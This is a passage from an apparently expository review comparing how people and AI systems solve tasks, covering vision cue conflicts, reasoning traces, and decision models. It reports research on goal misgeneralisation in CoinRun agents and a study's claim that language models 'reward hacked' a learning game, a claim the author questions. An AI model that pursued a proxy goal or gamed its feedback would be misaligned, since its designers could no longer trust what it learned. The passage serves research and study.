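They instead weakened one cue at a time, without putting cues in conflict, and measured how much accuracy remained. They disrupted shape by cutting each photograph into a grid and shuffling the squares. A 3 by 3 grid destroys the overall arrangement, and a 6 by 6 grid also breaks up the parts. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but largely keeps edges, and removed colour by making the picture grey. Twenty people and a range of networks classified 800 photographs, and each person saw only one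 version of each photograph. The table gives the percentage of original accuracy that remained.

| | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Smoothed | Grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The basic ResNet-50 lost almost three-quarters of its accuracy when the squares of the finer grid were shuffled. A network that classified by texture alone should still do well, since each square keeps its texture. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape, meaning contours and parts, and that better training greatly reduces this reliance. The results for CLIP, which learned to match images with captions, were closest to people's throughout.

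This is good evidence against the claim that networks rely only on texture, but it does not show that ResNet-50 uses texture as people do. Smoothing lowered the basic ResNet-50's accuracy by about a fifth but barely lowered people's. Smoothing was also the weaker treatment, leaving about 52 per cent of the texture in a picture by Burgert and colleagues' measures, while the finer shuffle left only 18 per cent of the shape. A stronger filter might have lowered accuracy further. The safest conclusion is that the older network depended more than people do on fine local detail, in both contours and surfaces.

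Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) raise a further problem in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*. Shape bias is a ratio, so a model that names the shape in 8 per cent of images and the texture in 2 per cent gets the same score as one that names them in 80 and 20 per cent. When networks could choose from all the ImageNet labels instead of a short list, they named the shape in only 4 per cent of the conflict images and the texture in 21 per cent. People asked to identify the textures often disagreed with one another.

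Kim and colleagues made cleaner images that present shape and texture separately. They scored each cue by the average of 1/r, where r is the position of the correct label in the network's ranking, so a label in second place scores 1/2. Texture's share of ResNet-50's combined score was 0.49, compared with a texture preference of 0.77 on the old images. Both figures could be right, because the new one measures how well the network can use each cue alone. ResNet-50 may use the two about equally well and still classify images by texture when they conflict, especially if the texture is easier to make out.

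"Shape" can mean different things. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) generated sets of 16 square patches that form one object, such as a wolf, in one arrangement and another, such as an elephant, in a different one. The two pictures differ only in arrangement. A model scores a point if it names both, which would happen by chance for about one pair in 81. Two networks with ImageNet accuracies of 76 and 75 per cent scored 24 and 78 per cent respectively on these pairs, and the best models approached the human level. Training on repainted images, which had greatly raised shape bias in 2018, barely improved the score, so it seems to have made networks use texture less without teaching them much about whole shapes.

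Texture-driven machines differ from shape-driven people, but machines do not share one general way of seeing. In *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026) tested recent vision-language models on seven other cue conflicts and collected ten human answers for each image. When a picture of one object had the name of another written across it, people chose the pictured object 67.5 per cent of the time, while models from a single family ranged from 29.4 to 96.5 per cent. When an image combined the coarse structure of one object with the fine detail of another, people chose the coarse structure 79.5 per cent of the time. Some models also favoured coarse structure, but less strongly, and others favoured fine detail.

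A model's default preference is also weak evidence of what it can do. Under a neutral prompt, four of the models each named the written word less than half the time, but when the prompt told them to name it, they did so at least 98 per cent of the time. Prompts about coarse and fine detail shifted the same models' answers by only 7 to 15 percentage points.

### The agent that ran past the coin

Conflict tests also work on learned policies, where the rival rules specify different goals. In the video game CoinRun, a figure starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents that were rewarded only for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. When the experimenters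 then placed the coin at random, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level, still dodging enemies.

They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, and distinguish it from plain incompetence, such as running into an enemy. Under their definition, the agent must earn little reward in the new setting, and its path τ must satisfy p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ). p_agt(τ) is the probability of the path if an agent pursuing some reward produced it, and p_dev(τ) is its probability if an arbitrary policy with no particular goal produced it.

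The agent's behaviour would also fit a rule of heading for the tall wall at the end of each level, but further experiments by Langosco and colleagues favoured "go right". However, the agent missed the coin slightly less often than an agent that could not see it would have. A follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), suggests that such a small difference may only reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

Changing the training levels largely cured the problem, though how much variety is enough depends on the task. Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the original result and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level later went for coins wherever they were. In the 2023 follow-up, an agent that kept learning in the changed levels, without receiving any reward there, also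 learned to pursue the coin. In a maze game, however, agents that had learned to find cheese in the top right corner continued to rely on location until the cheese had appeared across quite a large area during training.

In another maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of the trials they counted, which shows that it had learned to follow colour more than shape. Both had predicted the reward equally well, so whether following colour is a shortcut depends on which feature the designers intended as the goal.

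### Games without familiar objects

The same technique can reveal people's assumptions. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, built a game in which a player must fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding enemies and spikes. They then redrew the game to hide familiar cues, without changing its rules, rewards or shortest solution. A new group of 120 people played each version without being told the goal.

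| Version of the game | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Objects drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Misleading pictures, such as enemies drawn as coins | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| Empty space drawn to look like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| As above, with every platform and ladder looking different | 7.6 | 14.8 |
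| All these cues hidden together | 20 | 40 |

Players' routes show how they used these cues. Nearly everyone reached the key before the door in the original game, but only 42 of 120 did in the version with plain blocks. Players did worse when they couldn't tell which things were objects than when they couldn't tell what the objects were, which suggests that people explore by heading for whatever stands out. When everything was hidden, many players gave up, and the experimenters had to raise the pay to keep people playing. The average of 20 minutes probably understates the difficulty if the people who quit were the ones having the most trouble.

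A learning agent that began with no knowledge of the world was much less affected. The full game was too hard for it, so Dubey and colleagues used a smaller one. Hiding what the objects were, which things were objects, or where the figure could walk and climb made no significant difference. The agent took nearly twice as long when similar things no longer looked alike, probably because convolutional networks have a built-in tendency to treat similar-looking things alike. But because it knew nothing about keys or ladders, it needed far more actions than people did, about 4 million compared with about 3,000 in a simple version with ordinary graphics.

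Human assumptions can also act as shortcuts. In another small game, players saw a robot and a princess and went straight to the princess, which ended the game, so they missed rewards hidden in the empty space. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward. The players assumed that the princess was the goal, which had presumably served them well in other games.

### Altered alphabets

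Almost any standard puzzle may have appeared in a language model's training data, so researchers alter the puzzles. In a letter-string analogy, "a b c" becomes "a b d", and the solver has to change "j k l" in the same way. The usual answer is "j k m". A solver could get it by working out the rule (replace the last letter with its successor) or by drawing on familiar sequences. If the puzzle comes with a fictional alphabet in which e and m have traded places, a solver using the rule would answer "j k e", while one relying on familiar sequences would still answer "j k m".

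Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave such problems to 263 people and three OpenAI models. Some alphabets had up to 20 letters out of place, and others used symbols instead of letters. On the simplest problems, averaged over all the alphabets, people got 75 per cent right, GPT-3 49, GPT-4 45 and GPT-3.5 35. People did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models' accuracy fell sharply as the alphabets became less familiar. On the most complex problems, people did poorly too, getting 26 per cent right, and changing the alphabet made little difference for people or models.

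The drop could mean that the models were matching familiar patterns instead of reasoning by analogy. Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu, whose earlier claims about GPT-3 had prompted the test, suggested in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) that the difficulty was counting. Finding a letter's place in an unfamiliar alphabet requires counting, which language models were known to do badly. When GPT-4 could write and run code to count, it solved problems of this kind at roughly the human level. Counting is a less complete explanation because Lewis and Mitchell had checked that the models could usually name the next or previous letter in a fictional alphabet. But a full problem may require several such steps, and an error in any of them makes the answer wrong.

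Some newer models have overcome the difficulty. Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, tested five models on 1,200 problems each, using one scrambled alphabet. GPT-5.4 got 99.2 per cent right when the letters in a string were neighbours in the alphabet and 97.3 per cent when they were two places apart. Kimi-K3 got 90.5 and 85.3 per cent, but GLM-5.3 got 58.7 and 29.5 per cent. In earlier research, people got 51.5 per cent on the wider spacing.

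GPT-5.4 cannot be reciting the ordinary alphabet, so the weakness of the earlier models is not inherent in language models. Its near-perfect scores still don't show that it solves the problems the way people do. Other models' overall scores hide uneven results. For example, Qwen3.8-27B solved 62.7 per cent of the problems with wider spacing overall, but only 3 per cent of those that required repairing a sequence with one wrong letter.

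### What a diagnostic input cannot settle

A diagnostic input distinguishes only the strategies that someone has thought of. If a learner's answer matches rule A but not rule B, it also matches every other rule that gives A's answer on that input. The experimenters could have varied the wall colours for months without discovering that the rats were using smell.

As a partial remedy, Geirhos and colleagues recommend checking how well a deliberately limited program does on the same test. For example, a program that answers questions about a film without access to the film should fail. If it does well, the questions contain a shortcut, even if nobody has identified it. The network restricted to tiny patches served the same purpose in the texture experiments. When a limited program succeeds, the test can't rule out that a more capable one uses the same shortcut, but this doesn't prove that it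 does.

Artificial inputs may also cause behaviour that ordinary ones do not. If a cat is repainted with elephant skin, a network's answer may depend on how strongly the new texture shows. Burgert and colleagues' method has a similar weakness, because shuffling a photograph creates hard edges that were absent from the networks' training images. Unusual but real inputs avoid some of these problems. For example, many networks that recognise cows in fields fail to recognise them on beaches, which can be tested with unaltered photographs.

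## Traces of how a decision unfolds

When two strategies give the same answers, no diagnostic input can separate them, but researchers can use a *process trace*, a record of how a decision unfolds. Examples include the count of comparisons that distinguished Quicksort from Mergesort and the response times in Sternberg's memory experiment.

### What a trace records

The simplest trace is the order of choices. In the Iowa Gambling Task, a standard psychology experiment, a player draws cards from four decks. Decks A and B are riskier than C and D. Suppose one player draws from C six times and then from A four times, while another draws from A, C, B, D, A, C, D, B, C and D. If A and B pay equally well on average, and so do C and D, both players can expect the same winnings, because each drew six cards from the safer decks. But the first player repeated the previous choice eight times out of nine,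 while the second never repeated one.

Psychologists also count how often a player stays with a deck after a gain ("win-stay") and leaves it after a loss ("lose-shift"). A player who has worked out which decks are better over the long run can ignore a single loss, while one who goes by the last result will switch at once.

Other traces show what someone wanted to know before deciding. In one task, players turn over hidden tiles before saying which of two rows has the higher numbers. A player who turns over two tiles may give the same answer as one who turns over all ten. The last kind of trace is the time a decision takes. For a language model that reasons in writing, researchers usually instead count the *tokens* (words and fragments of words) that it produces before its answer.

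### Thirty one-minute tasks

Rmus and colleagues collected traces on 30 tasks, most of them standard in psychology, such as recalling digits in order or finding a red circle among red squares and blue circles. Each task had at most ten trials and took less than a minute. They kept data from 97 people. They also ran three AI agents through the whole set 50 times each, for a total of 150 runs. The agents were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each operating a web browser.

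On 13 of the tasks, the agents' scores did not differ significantly from people's. One was a CAPTCHA, a test websites use to block automated programs, in which the user clicks every picture that contains a given object. Despite their similar scores, people and agents clicked the pictures in different orders.

For each task, Rmus and colleagues trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, to tell human runs from agent runs. They measured its success by the *AUC* ("area under the curve"), the chance that it rates a randomly chosen human run as more likely to be human than a randomly chosen agent run. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. On the 13 tasks with equal scores, the classifiers averaged 0.88 when they used features of the process and 0.55 when they used only the score. With 97 people and 150 agent runs, there are 14,550 possible human-agent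 pairs, and a classifier with an AUC of 0.88 ranks about 12,800 of them correctly.

The 0.55 is less informative than it looks because Rmus and colleagues chose those 13 tasks for their similar scores, so a classifier that saw only the scores was bound to do badly. On the other 17 tasks, the gap was much smaller, 0.87 against 0.80. The process classifiers also usually had several features to work with rather than one, and some of those features were breakdowns of accuracy, such as the share of correct answers on easy and on hard sequences, which show error patterns rather than the steps someone took. Still, 0.88 is high for tests that last under a minute, and it shows that humans and machines can behave very differently even when their scores are equal.

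The agents also differed from one another. For three of the tasks, Rmus and colleagues report how far each agent's average features were from the human average, using Cohen's *d* (the difference divided by the spread among runs, with 0.8 conventionally considered large).

| | Turning over tiles | Drawing from decks | Sorting cards by a hidden rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.27 | 1.91 | 1.91 |
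| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.26 | 0.56 | 1.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.15 | 3.32 | 0.48 |

Each agent most resembled people on a different task, so the results don't suggest a single machine strategy. They also come from only three models, and 50 runs of one model are not equivalent to 50 different people. A classifier may have learned to recognise these three models rather than machines in general.

Some of the differences may not come from strategy. At each step, the agents received a screenshot and replied with a choice or a pair of coordinates, and other software then carried out the click. Several features, such as the smoothness of the cursor's path and the number of times it hovered over an option, could reflect that software. The instructions also differed. The experimenters told people that they would lose points for every tile they turned over, but the prompt they published for the agents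 does not include this penalty. An agent that turned over more tiles may have assumed there was no penalty.

Three of the four authors work for Proof of Human, a company that works on telling people from machines, so they have an interest in showing that it can be done. Any reliable difference is enough to tell the two apart, including one that comes from the interface, but an inference about strategy needs the stricter comparison.

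Rmus and colleagues trained models on process features, then used a classifier to judge whether the models' runs came from humans. The classifier labelled 66 per cent of the runs as human when it used the features the models had been trained on, 39 per cent when it used other features of the same task, and only 20 per cent on other tasks. A machine can therefore reproduce the features that researchers measure without acquiring the procedure that produces them in people.

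### Seconds and tokens

People and machines are rather alike on one kind of trace. Andrea Gregor de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues compared the time people spend on a problem with the number of tokens produced by a *reasoning model*, a language model trained to work through problems in writing before it answers. They didn't use the model's processing time because that depends largely on the hardware. Their preprint, *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, covered four kinds of problem, and the version published in PNAS in November 2025 covered seven.

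MIT News' *The cost of thinking* describes how problems that took people longer also took the models more tokens. The same pattern held across whole classes of problem, with arithmetic taking the least time and fewest tokens and ARC puzzles taking the most of both. In an ARC puzzle, the solver works out how one coloured grid turns into another and applies the same change to a new grid.

*Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) reports correlations of 0.34 to 0.89 between token counts and human times across the seven kinds of problem. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, so the token counts accounted for about 12 per cent of the variation in human times where the correlation was weakest and 79 per cent where it was strongest.

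This is some evidence against pure recall, because a machine that looked up stored answers, like Block's, would not need to spend longer on the problems that people find hard. But it is weak evidence that people and models share a procedure, because the work needed to solve a problem depends on the problem as well as the procedure. For example, on lists of 2, 4, 8 and 16 numbers that are already in order, Quicksort makes 1, 6, 28 and 120 comparisons if it takes the first item as its pivot, and Mergesort makes 1, 4, 12 and 32. The correlation between the two sets of counts is above 0.99, although the procedures are different, because both need more comparisons for longer lists. The difference appears only when the length stays the same and the order changes, which can lower Quicksort's count while raising Mergesort's.

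With written problems, length is again an obvious common cause, since a longer text takes people longer to read and gives a model more to discuss. In Arthur's (2026) *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, 120 people read the beginning and end of very short stories and chose which of two explanations better connected them. Item length alone correlated at 0.67 with the time people took. After Arthur removed the effect of length, the token counts of seven reasoning models still correlated with human times, at 0.23 to 0.55.

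However, DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary language model, reached 0.20 when prompted to think step by step, which was not reliably lower than the 0.33 of its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1. Arthur also found that people got 82.5 per cent right on the items that DeepSeek-R1 answered correctly and 47.8 per cent on those it got wrong, which is about chance with two options. Some of those items may have been ambiguous, which would slow down any careful reader, human or machine.

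The match doesn't extend to every task. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) compared token counts with human response times in experiments on made-up words, and found no consistent relationship for OpenAI's o4-mini and none at all for DeepSeek-R1. According to *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026), changing a model's reasoning-effort setting did not alter how closely its token counts followed human times.

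Comparing different attempts at the same problem is more revealing. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) did this with data released by de Varda and colleagues. On the grid puzzles, people's successful attempts took about 27 per cent longer than failed attempts at the same puzzle. Some people seem to have given up early, since the median number of changes to the grid was 16 in the quickest quarter of failed attempts and 79 in the slowest quarter. The models' failed attempts ran longer than their successful ones. They also contained more expressions of doubt, such as "wait" and "actually", than successful attempts of similar length.

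People and models both worked longer on the harder puzzles, but they differed in when they kept going. This finding is limited because each model tried each puzzle only once, so Wang was comparing different models on a puzzle rather than successful and failed attempts by a single model. The pattern also varied with the task. On problems about relations, such as inferring that A is taller than C from two other comparisons, successful attempts were longer for both people and models when Wang analysed the two groups separately.

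Critics have also questioned whether tokens measure effort at all. De Varda himself told MIT News that the models' reasoning text often contains errors or nonsense even when the final answer is right, and that the actual computation is probably non-linguistic. Whether written reasoning reflects the real cause of an answer is a larger question than whether its length tracks difficulty. In replies to their critics, which Wang summarises, de Varda and colleagues defend the correlation but leave open which algorithm explains it, which seems right. Sternberg could use response times to choose between procedures because they predicted different slopes. Researchers could use token counts in a similar way if they found problems that are about equally hard overall but should take different numbers of tokens under different candidate procedures.

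### Choosing which potion to brew

In nearly all these tasks, the experimenter sets the goal. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) used a game in which players set their own. On each turn, the player chooses one of six potions, picks two or four ingredients in order, and learns only whether the recipe worked. Some recipes contain parts of others. After some practice, players had 144 turns to spend as they liked, then took a surprise test on all six potions. The researchers compared 175 people with five language models, each of which played a text version 50 times.

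They measured the variety of a player's goals by *entropy*,

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of turns spent on potion i. H is 0 for a player who only ever tries one potion and about 1.79 for one who tries all six equally often. The table gives averages for people and four of the models.

| | Success on free turns | Success on the test | Same potion as last turn | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
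| People | 40% | 64% | 54% | 1.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 99% | 53% | 1.51 |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 22% | 93% | 0.12 |
| Qwen3 32B | 68% | 19% | 94% | 0.20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% | 16% | 93% | 0.12 |

People varied widely, but they tended to learn the recipes gradually and then practise them in rotation. GPT-5 typically found the recipe for one easy potion and kept brewing it. Its median test score was 17 per cent, or one potion in six. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the first potion on the list most often in every run, and usually failed to brew it. The fifth model, Centaur, which its developers had trained on human choices, changed potions more often than people did and also scored poorly on the test.

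Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception. It repeated potions and chose easy ones about as often as people did, and it learned nearly everything. But its goals were somewhat less varied than people's, and no model reproduced the range of differences between individual people.

Molinaro and colleagues describe the behaviour of GPT-5 and Qwen3 as "reward hacking", meaning that the models exploited a known solution to get positive feedback. That label seems too strong. Nobody had told the players about the test or offered them anything for learning more recipes, so repeating a recipe that works is sensible for a player who thinks the goal is to brew potions successfully. People may have tried other recipes out of curiosity or boredom. In Marr's terms, this is a difference at the top level, in what the player is trying to do, and it doesn't show that people and GPT-5 would pursue the same goal differently.

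The choice of ingredients is better evidence about procedure. Many people searched in a fixed order, such as trying the first ingredient with the second, then the first with the third. This saves effort because they only had to remember the last combination they tried. People did this about 13 times on average, while every model averaged fewer than four. The models needed this method less because they had access to a full record of their previous turns. But they did not start searching in order even when the researchers cut the record to as few as the last 12 turns.

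To test whether the text version of the game explained the results, Molinaro and colleagues had a newer model, GPT-5.4, play on a website that matched the one people had used. It chose the same potion as on the previous turn 84 per cent of the time and succeeded on only 27 per cent of its free turns, often repeating combinations that had already failed. Asking models to reason step by step had mixed effects. GPT-5 became even more repetitive, choosing the same potion 98 per cent of the time, while Gemini 2.5 Pro changed potions more often than people and got a perfect score on the six potions in the test. Findings about how one model explores are therefore a poor guide to how another does, and newer models may behave differently.

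### Thinking aloud

Psychologists sometimes ask people to think aloud as they work, which gives a much more detailed trace than clicks or response times. Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, compared 1,346 transcripts of people thinking aloud with 450 written reasoning traces from 15 language models. Both groups worked on the same 30 problems: ten word problems, ten that asked for a diagnosis and a remedy, and ten open-ended cases. One diagnosis problem concerned a close friend who is warm in person but takes a day or two to answer messages.

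The researchers listed 28 elements of reasoning from the psychological literature, such as setting goals, breaking a problem into parts, checking a step and judging the limits of one's own knowledge. A language model, GPT-4.1, then marked each element in each transcript as absent (0), partly present (1) or present (2).

Every element that people used also appeared in the models' traces. When adjusted for length, 25 of the 28 were more common in the models. People more often considered their circumstances, abilities and knowledge. In the problem about the friend, one person talked about why slow replies hurt, while a modestly sized model discussed "the user" as an outside observer and worked through the possible diagnoses step by step.

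People and models differed more in how they went wrong. Logical coherence averaged 1.81 in people's correct transcripts and 1.02 in their incorrect ones. In the models' traces, the difference was only 0.18, so a failed trace usually still read as a coherent argument. People who reached a wrong answer also talked more about their own limits, and some said they were bad at this type of problem. Checking of individual steps averaged 0.79 in the models' correct traces and 0.21 in their incorrect ones. People spoke more about their goals and their own limits on open-ended problems than on the word problems, while models wrote less about both.

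These comparisons are less direct than they look. As Li and colleagues acknowledge, people leave well-practised steps unsaid when they think aloud, so an element missing from a transcript may still have been part of the person's thinking. The published averages also imply that about two in five of the human transcripts ended in a correct answer, compared with about four in five of the models', so the overall frequencies mix differences in strategy with differences in skill. For problems without a checkable answer, GPT-4.1 judged each response against one written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, so "correct" there partly means similar to what a language model would say.

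Perhaps the most useful result concerns the order of the elements. In a larger set of problems, models most often began by deriving consequences from the facts given, whereas the traces that ended in correct answers tended to begin by picking out which facts mattered. People most often began that way too on the diagnosis problems and open-ended cases. Li and colleagues then tested whether the order mattered by giving models written guidance based on the sequence in successful traces. On open-ended problems, the accuracy of the five strongest models rose by 9.7 percentage points on average. Among the five weakest, the change ranged from a gain of 21 points to a loss of 15. The guidance also explained how to carry out each step, so the order may not explain all of the improvement, but the strong models could evidently follow a more effective procedure than their default one.

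## Fitting one decision model to humans and machines

Process traces give a researcher many separate measures of each decision maker, but no common scale for comparing them. A *decision model* can provide one. It is a set of equations with a few adjustable numbers, called parameters. Each parameter has a plain meaning, such as how quickly old evidence loses its influence. To fit the model, a researcher finds the parameter values that make a player's choices most probable. A researcher who fits the same model to people, AI systems and a program that plays perfectly can describe all three in the same terms.

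### Four buttons

*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task designed for this kind of comparison. One of four buttons shows red 90 per cent of the time and green otherwise, and the other three show each colour half the time. The player presses one button per round for 2 to 15 rounds, then says which button is biased. Only this final answer scores points, so the task separates *sampling* (choosing which button to press for evidence) from *inference* (working out the answer from the evidence).

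The game may hide up to three buttons in each round. A player who keeps pressing the same button may be following the evidence or merely repeating themselves. When that button is hidden, a player who is following the evidence will move to the next most likely one.

Before the first press, each button has a probability of 0.25 of being the biased one. Suppose the player presses A and sees red. The probability of red is 0.9 if A is biased and 0.5 if another button is, so the overall probability is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.6. By Bayes' rule, the probability that A is biased is now 0.25 × 0.9 / 0.6 = 0.375, and the probability for each of the others is 0.25 × 0.5 / 0.6, or about 0.208. Each red from a button multiplies its odds of being the biased one, relative to any other button, by 1.8. Each green multiplies them by 0.2, so it takes three reds to outweigh one green.

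A player with these beliefs might always name A, or might name it only somewhat more often than the rest. The decision model captures this with a *sharpness* parameter, κ. For a player with perfect memory and no favourite button, the probability of naming button i is

pᵢ^κ / Σⱼ pⱼ^κ,

where pᵢ is the probability that button i is biased. The table shows what this gives after a single red from A.

| Sharpness | Names A | Names each other button |
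|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% |
| 1 | 37.5% | 20.8% |
| 3 | 66% | 11% |
| 10.5 | 99.4% | 0.2% |

At a sharpness of 0 the player ignores the evidence, and at 1 the player's choices match the probabilities. The last row uses the value Guiomar and colleagues obtained when they fitted the decision model to perfect play. Fitting estimates sharpness from a player's choices. If a player chose A in 66 out of 100 games in this position, the best estimate of their sharpness would be about 3.

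Other parameters describe how a player might use the evidence imperfectly. The *memory* parameter, β, is zero for a player who gives every press its full weight. If β is positive, the player is forgetful, and evidence from round u has a weight of e^(−β(t − u)) by round t. If β is negative, the player is stubborn, and the weight is e^(β(u − 1)), so the first press counts fully and each later one counts less. Suppose A shows red in round 1 and B shows red in round 2. With perfect memory and a sharpness of 1, the player names each of them 32 per cent of the time. With β at 0.5, the player names B 34 per cent of the time and A 27 per cent, and with β at −0.5 these figures swap.

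*Inertia* is a tendency to press the last button again regardless of what it showed. A value of 0.7 roughly doubles the odds of repeating the press. *Bias* is a fixed preference for particular buttons, so a player with a bias of 0.4 towards A chooses it 40 per cent of the time before seeing any evidence. The decision model also has a separate sharpness for sampling, which increases as evidence accumulates, and a parameter for how well the player avoids hidden buttons.

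### Similar scores, opposite weaknesses

An exact calculation shows that no policy in this game does better than pressing the most probable available button in every round and naming the most probable one at the end. This policy succeeds in 41.7 per cent of games with two rounds, 83.4 per cent with 15, and 67.8 per cent on average. The 46 people in the study, who played 100 games each, succeeded in about 61 per cent.

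To find out where players lost points, Guiomar and colleagues calculated how often perfect inference from the evidence each player collected would have given the right answer. The loss from sampling is how far this figure falls below perfect play, and the loss from inference is how far the player's actual success rate falls below this figure. They tested 28 language models, eight of them both with low reasoning, where the model wrote a little before each choice, and with extended reasoning, where it wrote a great deal.

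| | Points lost by sampling | Points lost by inference |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1.5 | 5.8 |
| Eight language models, low reasoning | about 8 | about 14 |
| The same models, extended reasoning | 5.1 | 2.9 |

People and the models with extended reasoning lost similar amounts, 7.3 and 8 percentage points, but for different reasons, which success rates alone would not have shown. People gathered evidence almost perfectly but made more mistakes in using it, while the models chose their evidence less well and then drew nearly the best conclusions from it.

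The fitted parameters suggest that extended reasoning helped by moving the models' memory parameter closer to zero and making their final answers sharper. It had less effect on their sampling. The amount of writing alone does not explain this difference, because gpt-oss-20b wrote roughly 8,000 to 12,000 tokens per sampling round and 2,000 to 5,000 per final answer, yet its sampling improved less.

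There are exceptions to these averages. Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning lost 2.8 points by sampling, which was not reliably worse than people. Grok 3 mini lost 1.7 points by inference, even with low reasoning. Individual people's success rates ranged from about 37 to 77 per cent. The interfaces also differed, because a language model could waste a round by naming a hidden button, which people could not click. However, people followed the best sampling rule more closely than the models even when Guiomar and colleagues counted only valid presses, so wasted rounds can't be the whole explanation.

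### Earning while learning

In most real decisions, gathering evidence means giving something up. A *bandit* task, named after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine, includes this trade-off. The player repeatedly chooses between machines with unknown payouts and keeps whatever each choice earns, so trying an unfamiliar machine means giving up the likely earnings from a familiar one. *Comparing Exploration—Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used two such tasks. In one, 45 people had chosen ten times between two machines with fixed average payouts. In the other, 31 people had chosen 300 times between four machines whose payouts drifted.

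Their decision model gives each machine a score,

Q + φS + ρ (if it was the last machine chosen),

where Q is the player's estimate of the payout and S is the uncertainty of that estimate. A parameter β then controls how reliably the player picks the highest score. A low β means a lot of *random exploration*, or unpredictable choice. A high φ means *directed exploration*, or deliberately trying machines because they are uncertain. The parameter ρ measures *perseveration*, the tendency to repeat a choice.

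Zhang and colleagues checked their method with parameters typical of people in the four-machine task (β ≈ 0.17, φ ≈ 0.88 and ρ ≈ 5.4). Suppose a player with these values faces two machines, and estimates A's reward at 50, with an uncertainty of 2, and B's at 47, with an uncertainty of 8. B's extra uncertainty more than makes up for its lower estimate, so the player chooses B about 60 per cent of the time. If the player's last choice was A, perseveration adds 5.4 to A's score, and the probability of choosing B falls to about 37 per cent.

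In the two-machine task, ordinary language models such as GPT-4o mini explored more randomly than people and showed little directed exploration. Asking them to think out loud, or letting a reasoning model think more, made exploration more directed and less random. With more thinking, o3-mini showed more directed exploration than people. These differences barely showed in results. People chose the machine with the best record so far 89 per cent of the time, compared with 84 to 96 per cent for the AI models.

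The four-machine task separated them more clearly. People earned the most. The ordinary models explored more randomly than people, and for Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, φ was negative even when they thought out loud, meaning they avoided uncertain machines. Reasoning models earned much more than the ordinary models, and two came close to people's earnings, but they still showed almost no effective directed exploration. Those two therefore reached similar earnings in a different way. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may explore differently.

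In both studies, the language models gathered evidence more haphazardly than people did, even when they used it well. They explored too little only in the bandit task, where they neglected options they knew little about. In the four-button task, the best sampling rule is to press the leading candidate, and the models lost points by straying from it.

### Guessing what others will guess

In games against other people, the best choice depends on how far ahead the opponents think. In the guessing game, also called a beauty contest, every player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to a given fraction of the average, such as two-thirds, wins. If the others choose at random, their average will be about 50, so the best guess is about 33. If the others have worked that out, the best guess is about 22. If everyone continues this reasoning indefinitely, they all choose 0, which is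 the game's *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no player could do better by changing only their own.

Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) gave five language models 16 versions of the game that researchers had earlier tried on people (*Strategizing with AI*, *Journal of Economic Behavior & Organization*). In a simple decision model, a player who starts at 50 and takes k steps of reasoning guesses 50pᵏ, where p is the fraction. The table compares students and language models by applying this formula to their average guesses in two versions with 18 players.

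| | Guess, fraction 2/3 | Steps | Guess, fraction 1/2 | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 36.7 | 0.8 | 27.1 | 0.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 22.2 | 2.0 | 19.6 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o | 22.0 | 2.0 | 20.4 | 1.3 |
| Claude Sonnet | 16.2 | 2.8 | 12.7 | 2.0 |
| Gemini Flash | 14.9 | 3.0 | 9.2 | 2.4 |
| Llama | 2.8 | 7.1 | 2.0 | 4.6 |

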